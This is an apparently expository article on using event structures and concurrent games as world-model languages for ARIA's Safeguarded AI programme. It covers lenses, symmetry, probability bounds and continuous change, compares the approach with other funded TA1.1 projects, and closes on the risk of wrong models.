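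One remedy is to keep the internal moves in the strategy as neutral events, which belong to neither player. This keeps the failure visible, but copycat is no longer an identity, because every composition with it adds more neutral events. Castellan and colleagues therefore hide the neutral events but attach a list of "stopping configurations" to the strategy. These are the visible parts of configurations in which no Player moves or neutral events remain possible. For the faulty system they are ∅ and {alarm}, and for the sound one only {alarm}. The stopping configurations of a composed system come from those of its parts, and copycat is an identity again.

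They also proved that two strategies are guaranteed to pass the same tests exactly when their stopping configurations, including infinite ones, have the same traces (sequences of moves). Every point at which a run can get stuck matters here, not only the first as in sequential models, because a test can run two threads in parallel and use one to detect what happens after the first such point.

The problem does not arise if the system is deterministic before hiding. But models that over-approximate a real system are usually nondeterministic, because they allow extra behaviour. Probabilities can help. If the dispatcher uses each channel half the time, the composed valuation gives {alarm} the value 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 is the chance of silence.

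### Lenses as special games

The careful robot can read its battery. To model a robot that cannot, the modeller can use the access levels in Winskel's games of imperfect information, where a move may depend only on moves at the same or a lower level. The modeller assigns level 1 to the request and the robot's moves, and level 2 to the battery reports. This rules out the careful strategy, because its moves depend on the battery reports. Halting after every request still wins, but no strategy would win if the robot also had to go whenever the battery was sound.

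With access levels, lenses turn out to be strategies. A lens is a pair of functions that programmers use to read and update part of a larger piece of data. For example, one function reads the postcode from an address, and the other takes the old address and a new postcode and returns the new address. In general they have the types

read: A₁ → B₁ and write: A₁ × B₂ → A₂.

Winskel considers games with two parallel parts, A₁ with only Player's moves at level 1 and A₂ with only Opponent's moves at level 2. Opponent can see Player but Player cannot see Opponent, as if through a one-way mirror. The deterministic strategies from one such game, A, to another, B, correspond exactly to lenses. A lens's "read" function has only one argument because no move in B₁ can depend on a move in B₂. Composing two strategies composes their lenses in the usual way. The read functions are applied in order, and the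 combined write takes x and y to write(x, write′(read(x), y)), where write′ belongs to the second lens.

If the strategies need not be deterministic, the same games give "optics", in which a hidden store carries information from the forward part to the backward part. If Opponent's moves may depend on Player's within a game, the deterministic strategies are "dependent lenses", where the earlier moves determine which updates are possible.

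Several other theories of world models use lenses, so these theorems could help to translate between those theories and games. The theorems apply to "stable" functions, in which each finite piece of output needs a definite minimum of input. They would not be enough for a lens on continuous water levels. Winskel outlines how to attach probabilistic and real-number computations to the moves of a strategy, which might make such lenses possible.

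The article also shows how to turn a broad class of functions into strategies, and two of its examples resemble safety devices. A "detector" works much like a monitor, making a move once it has detected every event in a chosen set. A "blocker" holds back chosen moves until the environment makes a particular move, much like a step that needs human approval.

### Strategies with symmetry

A warehouse with a hundred identical robots has many histories that differ only in which robot did what. An event structure with symmetry records which histories are essentially the same by matching the events of one configuration one-to-one with the events of another. If two configurations match, anything that can happen next in one has a counterpart in the other. Symmetry is also needed when a program uses the same input several times, since the copies of the input should be interchangeable.

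The difficulty is deciding which maps still count as strategies. Work from 2014 gave conditions under which copycat remains an identity, but not all of them were necessary. Paquet and Winskel found the exact conditions in 2026. If strategies that agree up to symmetry are treated as the same, the conditions are innocence and a looser form of receptivity, in which a move by Opponent needs a counterpart only up to symmetry.

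Their main theorem states this as a single property. A map is a strategy in this sense exactly when it induces a "Street fibration", a notion from category theory due to Ross Street. Each configuration x of S reaches a position σx in the game, which can be changed by taking back some of Player's moves, adding moves by Opponent, or swapping in a symmetric position. The map induces a Street fibration if, for every such change to σx, there is an essentially unique change to x that matches it up to symmetry. The condition for taking back Player's moves corresponds to innocence, and the condition for adding Opponent's moves corresponds to receptivity.

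The theorem tidies the theory's foundations but does not provide a new way to verify a controller. It shows that the general theory includes "thin" games, which take a more restrictive approach to symmetry and are common in work on programming languages. Paquet and Winskel also translate strategies into profunctors, which generalise relations between sets, but the translation loses causal information that affects composition. They found exact conditions for a stricter notion of sameness as well, though a description in terms of fibrations is still an open problem.

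Paquet and Winskel write that the work brings them closer to formalising concurrent games in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and that they will pursue this. For Safeguarded AI, such a formalisation would probably be more useful than the theorem, because a proof certificate for a composed controller would rely on general facts about composition, which a checker could then confirm.

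## How event structures compare with other theories of world models

In April 2024, ARIA issued the call for TA1.1 proposals under Dalrymple, listing what the finished languages should be able to do. Each team had only to solve a problem that was "plausibly critical" to meeting the whole list, so a theory with gaps is acceptable if other projects can fill them. ARIA also wrote that it was unlikely to fund approaches that conflict with probabilistic or causal modelling. Event structures are compatible with both, since they have causation built in and valuations add probability.

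### Joining models

The call lists three ways in which models should combine. Parallel systems should agree on a shared boundary, the behaviour of one system should set the parameters of another, and a system should be able to switch between modes, as a reservoir does between normal operation and flood.

Composing strategies already lets one system's output feed into another, as with the robot's sensor and planner. For shared boundaries, Paquet and Winskel use a "pseudo-pullback", a version of the synchronisation step in which the shared moves need to match only up to symmetry. In category theory this is a kind of limit, and the call suggests using a looser construction, the lax limit, for shared boundaries.

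Modes are harder to represent with event structures. A modeller can describe a change of mode as an event on which every event in the new mode depends, but a reservoir that returns to normal after each flood then needs a new copy of its normal events each time. A Petri net avoids the copies by representing the cycle once.

The call also asks for ways to relate models to one another and to measure how far apart they are. A map from a detailed event structure to a simpler one sends every history of the detailed model to a history of the simpler one, which is the containment that a sound over-approximation needs. Maps do not measure the distance between two models.

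### Several kinds of uncertainty

World models should be able to combine probability, nondeterminism (several possibilities without probabilities) and partiality (a process may never produce a result). Event structures can represent all three, using valuations for probabilities, Opponent's moves for nondeterminism and positive drops for the chance that a process stops. Fernandes and colleagues also conclude that Winskel's event structures support nondeterministic and probabilistic effects.

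But the programme needs bounds more than exact probabilities. In the report on the March 2024 meeting, Dalrymple calls "imprecise reachability probabilities" the most critical feature of the systems to be modelled. A single valuation gives only one number for each configuration. The call suggests credal sets as a baseline, which are sets of probability distributions that contain every weighted average of their members.

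A set of valuations could do this job. The conditions on a valuation are all linear in the values of v, so the valuations on an event structure form a set of this kind, and further linear bounds keep it so. Suppose the engineers know only that the robot's battery is low with probability between 0.15 and 0.25. Then

v({s, g, b}) ≤ v({s, b}) ≤ v({b}) ≤ 0.25,

where the first two inequalities are instances of the drop condition and the last is the engineers' estimate. The robot therefore goes on a low battery with probability at most 0.25. In a larger model, a linear program could find the best bound and return a weight for each inequality, so that the weighted sum proves it. A checker would only have to do the addition. This is close to the form of certificate in the call, which asks for linear inequalities between probabilities at different points in time.

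If the engineers also know that the robot goes with probability 0.9, independently of the battery, the bound falls to 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The calculation is still linear because 0.9 is a known number. If both probabilities are uncertain, assuming independence means multiplying two unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear and the method no longer applies directly. The linear program also has one unknown for each configuration. The robot has 12 configurations, but a power grid would have far too many. This argument comes from comparing the definition of a valuation with ARIA's call, not from a published method.

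### Continuous change

The call lists Petri nets and Markov chains, but also ordinary, partial and stochastic differential equations, and hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden jumps. Plain event structures describe only discrete events, as Winskel acknowledged in 1983. Paquet and Winskel cite an extension of concurrent games to continuous probability distributions, which lets a move carry a random real number such as a water level, but the level still cannot change between moves.

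The best reply is that a safety model may need only the moments at which the level passes certain marks. But stochastic differential equations usually get their noise from Brownian motion, and a Brownian path that reaches 2 metres crosses that mark infinitely often in any interval afterwards, however short. If every crossing is an event and later events depend on earlier ones, any event after that interval has infinitely many causes, which the first axiom forbids. The modeller can avoid this by using two marks and counting only a rise past 2 metres, then a fall past 1.9 metres, and so on, because a continuous path can alternate between the two marks only finitely often in a finite time.

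Durations are also difficult, because causal dependency doesn't represent how long anything takes. Suppose a gate must open before the water passes three metres. The modeller has to show from the differential equation that the water needs, say, at least ten minutes to rise from two metres to three, and that the gate opens within five. The event structure can then make "the level passes three metres" depend on "the gate opens". The hard part is the timing proof, which uses the continuous theory, and the event structure connects its result to the rest of the plant. This reply, like the point about Brownian motion, follows from the definitions, but no published work has tested it.

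### Storing and revising a model

ARIA wants models stored as data and revised through small patches, each requiring only a small change to the proof certificate. A finite event structure is easy to store as a list of events, their dependencies and the minimal inconsistent sets. For example, the one-line patch c ≤ g makes the robot wait for a report that the battery is sound.

The patch removes two of the 12 configurations, {s, g} and {s, g, b}. The other ten can keep their old probabilities, but the drop at {s, b} rises from 0 to 0.18. The robot used to go on a low battery with probability 0.18, and it now does nothing with that probability. A proof that the robot never goes on a low battery would now succeed, but a proof that it always responds to a request would fail. A version-control tool would have to detect both effects.

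Patches can form an event structure, because some patches depend on others, some conflict, and each coherent version of the model is a configuration. This helps organise a repository, but doesn't provide a way to update a certificate after a patch. Under the call, the language should also handle a neural network with about 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. An event structure can represent the network's outputs as moves, but it has no natural way to represent the arithmetic inside the network.

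### Two-dimensional Kripke semantics

An event structure gives a process a meaning, but engineers also need a logic for writing and proving specifications. According to ARIA's description, Kavvos's project originally aimed to develop such logics for state-based systems, with proofs that would also serve as certificates.

In Kripke semantics, a formula is true at some "worlds" and not at others. For intuitionistic logic, the worlds are states of knowledge, and w ⊑ v means that v has at least as much information as w. A formula true at w is also true at every such v. The implication φ → ψ is true at w if ψ is true at every such v where φ is true.

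Configurations ordered by inclusion fit this definition. In the robot example, the worlds are the robot's configurations, and each event stands for the formula that it has occurred. At the empty configuration, g → c is true if every history in which the robot has gone includes a report of a sound battery. This is false for the original robot, because the configuration {s, g} lacks c, and true after the patch. The formula (b ∧ c) → ⊥, where ⊥ is never true, expresses the conflict between the two reports. The logic can therefore express causal dependency and conflict directly.

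The second dimension is evidence. *Two-dimensional Kripke Semantics I* (Kavvos, 2024) replaces the order on worlds with a category, so there can be several arrows from w to v, each a different way of gaining the extra information. A formula has a set of proofs at each world, and an arrow from w to v turns every proof at w into a proof at v. The formula □φ holds at w when φ holds at every world accessible from w. A proof of □φ at w is a procedure that takes evidence that a world v is accessible from w and returns a proof of φ at v. If φ is a safety property, such a proof is much like a certificate containing a reason why each possible next state is acceptable.

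One configuration can be included in another in only one way, so ordinary event structures don't use the second dimension, but symmetry can supply it. In Paquet and Winskel's category of configurations, an arrow can match identical robots as well as add events. If x contains a request to one robot and y contains requests to two identical robots, there are two arrows from x to y. Kavvos's theorems assume that the category is "Cauchy-complete", which holds if identities are the only arrows f with f∘f = f. Arrows between configurations never merge two events, so f(f(e)) = f(e) implies f(e) = e. The category therefore meets the assumption, and Kavvos's theorems apply to it.

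Kavvos's papers make a much weaker connection. The first credits Nielsen, Plotkin and Winskel with an independent proof of a theorem about the lattices it uses. It also notes a "clear methodological similarity" to Winskel's work on bisimulation, although the two study maps between different kinds of object. The slides for a July 2024 conference talk, *Two-dimensional Kripke Semantics* (Kavvos, 2024), cite an article by Winskel on the same lattices.

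The sequel, *Two-dimensional Kripke Semantics II* (Kavvos 2024), acknowledges a grant from ARIA, so it is probably an output of the project. Its introduction does not mention event structures, and its main proposal suits them poorly. The worlds must form a distributive lattice, in which any two worlds have a joint extension, but {b} and {c} have none. One could add an artificial top world at which every formula is true, as Kavvos's lattices have, but with three mutually exclusive battery reports the distributive law would still fail. Joining two of the reports would give the top world, which overlaps with the third report in the whole of that report. The law would require this overlap to be empty, because each of the first two reports overlaps with the third only in the empty configuration.

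None of these papers uses event structures as world models. Kavvos may now be working on that connection. The call included a planned second phase of funding from September 2025, for which existing teams had to submit new proposals. ARIA was using the project's new title by that November, and the title probably comes from such a proposal.

### Four other funded approaches

The table compares event structures with four other TA1.1 projects. Their entries come mainly from ARIA's project descriptions, so they describe aims rather than results. A dash means the description does not mention the requirement.

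| Approach | Joining models | Uncertainty | Continuous change | Storage and revision | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event structures | Good for parallel parts and for output fed into input; recurring modes need copies | Probability, nondeterminism and partiality; bounds need sets of valuations | Only through discrete events | Easy to store if finite; no way to update proofs | Causal proofs and winning strategies, but no standard format |
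| Multimodal Petri nets (Hadzihasanovic) | Switches between modes | — | — | Combinatorial and diagrammatic syntax | "Safe-by-design" specification |
| Double categorical systems theory (Myers) | Main aim | — | Hybrid systems | Data formats for storing and operating on models | Formal verification, to be added |
| Quasi-Borel spaces (Kammar) | Embeds other formalisms | Probability, perhaps with imprecise probability | Stochastic processes | Syntax suited to type-checking and versioning | — |
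| Categorical probability (Staton) | Composable imprecise probability | Bounds on the chance of unsafe behaviour | Stochastic dynamical systems | Version control | — |

Amar Hadzihasanovic's multimodal Petri nets are the closest theory to event structures. A change of mode can alter which places, events and interactions a net has, so engineers could store a flood mode once even if it recurs. The standard unfolding of a Petri net into an event structure starts from a fixed net, so somebody would first have to extend it to multimodal nets.

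David Jaz Myers's framework could include event structures as one kind of system among several. It uses double categories, which have two kinds of arrow. In the version that Dalrymple's meeting discussed, one kind relates the interfaces between systems, and the other consists of the systems themselves. Games could serve as the interfaces and strategies as the systems. The framework is more general than event structures and better suited to be a common language for 22 teams, but a modeller who wants causes and conflicts still has to supply a theory of them.

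A quasi-Borel space is a set with a choice of which functions from the real numbers into it count as random elements. Such spaces give a sound theory of probability for programs that take other programs as input, which ordinary measure theory does not handle well. Ohad Kammar's team planned to use them as a common setting for other formalisms. Event structures could use quasi-Borel spaces for the data their moves carry. However, ARIA currently lists Kammar's project as closed and the other three as active.

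Sam Staton's work offers a theory of bounds on probability, which is what event structures most obviously lack. Mixing chance with free choice is delicate because the order matters. Someone who must guess a coin toss beforehand is right half the time, while someone who can see the coin is always right. According to Dalrymple, the programme's community had found a "commutative monad" that combines the two, meaning a way to add both to a calculation so that the order of independent steps makes no difference. In an event structure, the guess either depends on the toss or is concurrent with it, so the structure records which steps are independent. Event structures could therefore record who can know what, while Staton's theory provides the bounds on probability.

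Such collaborations would build on existing connections. Staton and Nicola Gambino have each written with Winskel. Gambino leads the TA1.1 project on profunctors, the structures into which Paquet and Winskel translate strategies. Owen Lynch is on both Myers's and Staton's teams.

### A medical procedure as a test case

In April 2025 David Corfield, who leads a TA1.1 project on philosophy and applied category theory, asked on the Category Theory Zulip server how researchers there viewed event structures. Corfield had been looking at a problem in clinical trial management for ARIA and wanted to specify a medical procedure. Corfield had found a paper that mentioned 13 varieties of event structure, a thesis by David Karcher that applied another variety to a clinical case, and a paper that used event structures to give meaning to clinical guidelines written in a business notation.

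The replies suggest that event structures were little known among the people ARIA had built its programme around. John Baez, a mathematician who has worked extensively on Petri nets, had never heard of them. Staton explained that a net is to its event structure as an automaton is to the language it accepts. Nets can differ in ways that nobody can observe, such as where their loops are, and still have the same event structure, which is their shared meaning. Baez replied that chemists use nets as a notation for differential equations, so they don't need to unfold them.

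Damiano Mazza, who knew the theory well, thought that event structures could describe any process, whether or not it came from a program, but added that someone would have to find out whether the machinery, especially bisimulation, is meaningful outside programming. Mazza also raised the problem of alternative causes, which would matter in medicine, where a patient may qualify for a treatment through either of two tests. Modelling such a procedure would require de Visme and Winskel's extension.

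Corfield said that none of the formalisms in this area seemed very far from Petri nets, and the thread ended without anyone choosing a formalism. Kavvos did not take part. The discussion shows that a TA1.1 researcher considered event structures for a practical problem five to seven months before ARIA is known to have listed them in a project title. There is no evidence in the thread that anybody went on to use them.

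### Very large unfoldings

Staton pointed out in the same thread that an unfolding can be infinite, and that nets with cycles are useful for verification because they are more often finite. The robot's unfolding can grow quickly. Each trip has four outcomes, so if each request depends on everything that happened on earlier trips, the eleventh request has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 copies, one for each history.

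This objection matters less for the call, since ARIA was more concerned with the length of a description than with how much computation it takes to use. The net itself stays short, and proofs don't have to list the copies. Every event has finitely many causes, so one can prove a property of all events by showing that it holds for an event whenever it holds for everything the event depends on. The call mentions this kind of induction among possible certificates, and the security-protocol proof used similar reasoning to cover any number of sessions.

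Bounds on probability can work in a similar way. If the chance of an accident on each trip is at most 0.0001 whatever happened before, the chance over a thousand trips is at most 0.1. The proof needs one argument that covers everything that could have happened before a trip, which is realistic only if past events can affect the next trip in just a few ways. A robot whose battery slowly wears out would need a bound that changes with age. The objection about size comes from a published discussion, and this reply follows from the axioms and ARIA's stated priorities.

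### Wrong models

A proof about a model does not protect anybody if the model is wrong. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, raises a version of this objection to world models that AI systems learn from data. Engineers may validate an autonomous vehicle for certain road and sensor conditions, but the vehicle must keep checking that those conditions hold while it is in use. Zou argues that safety assurance needs explicit operational assumptions and causal dependencies, which learned models often leave out.

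The best reply to the objection is that event structures make causal assumptions explicit. The configurations are all the histories that the model allows, so a single observed history that is not a configuration refutes the model. If the patched robot sets off without a report of a sound battery, a monitor can immediately detect that the model is wrong and hand control to a simpler backup system. Zou does not discuss event structures, so this reply is based on their definitions.

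A monitor can't detect an event that nobody thought to model, such as water from a forgotten stream, unless it affects something the monitor observes. Wrong probabilities also take a long time to find. To be 95% confident that the chance of an accident is below one in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 independent trials without an accident. To reduce this risk, ARIA's call asks for guarantees that hold across a class of probability models. That helps when an estimate is somewhat off, but not when every model in the class omits the event. Any certificate that rests on an untested model is open to doubt for this reason, and since the other four approaches have the same weakness, it doesn't favor them over event structures.
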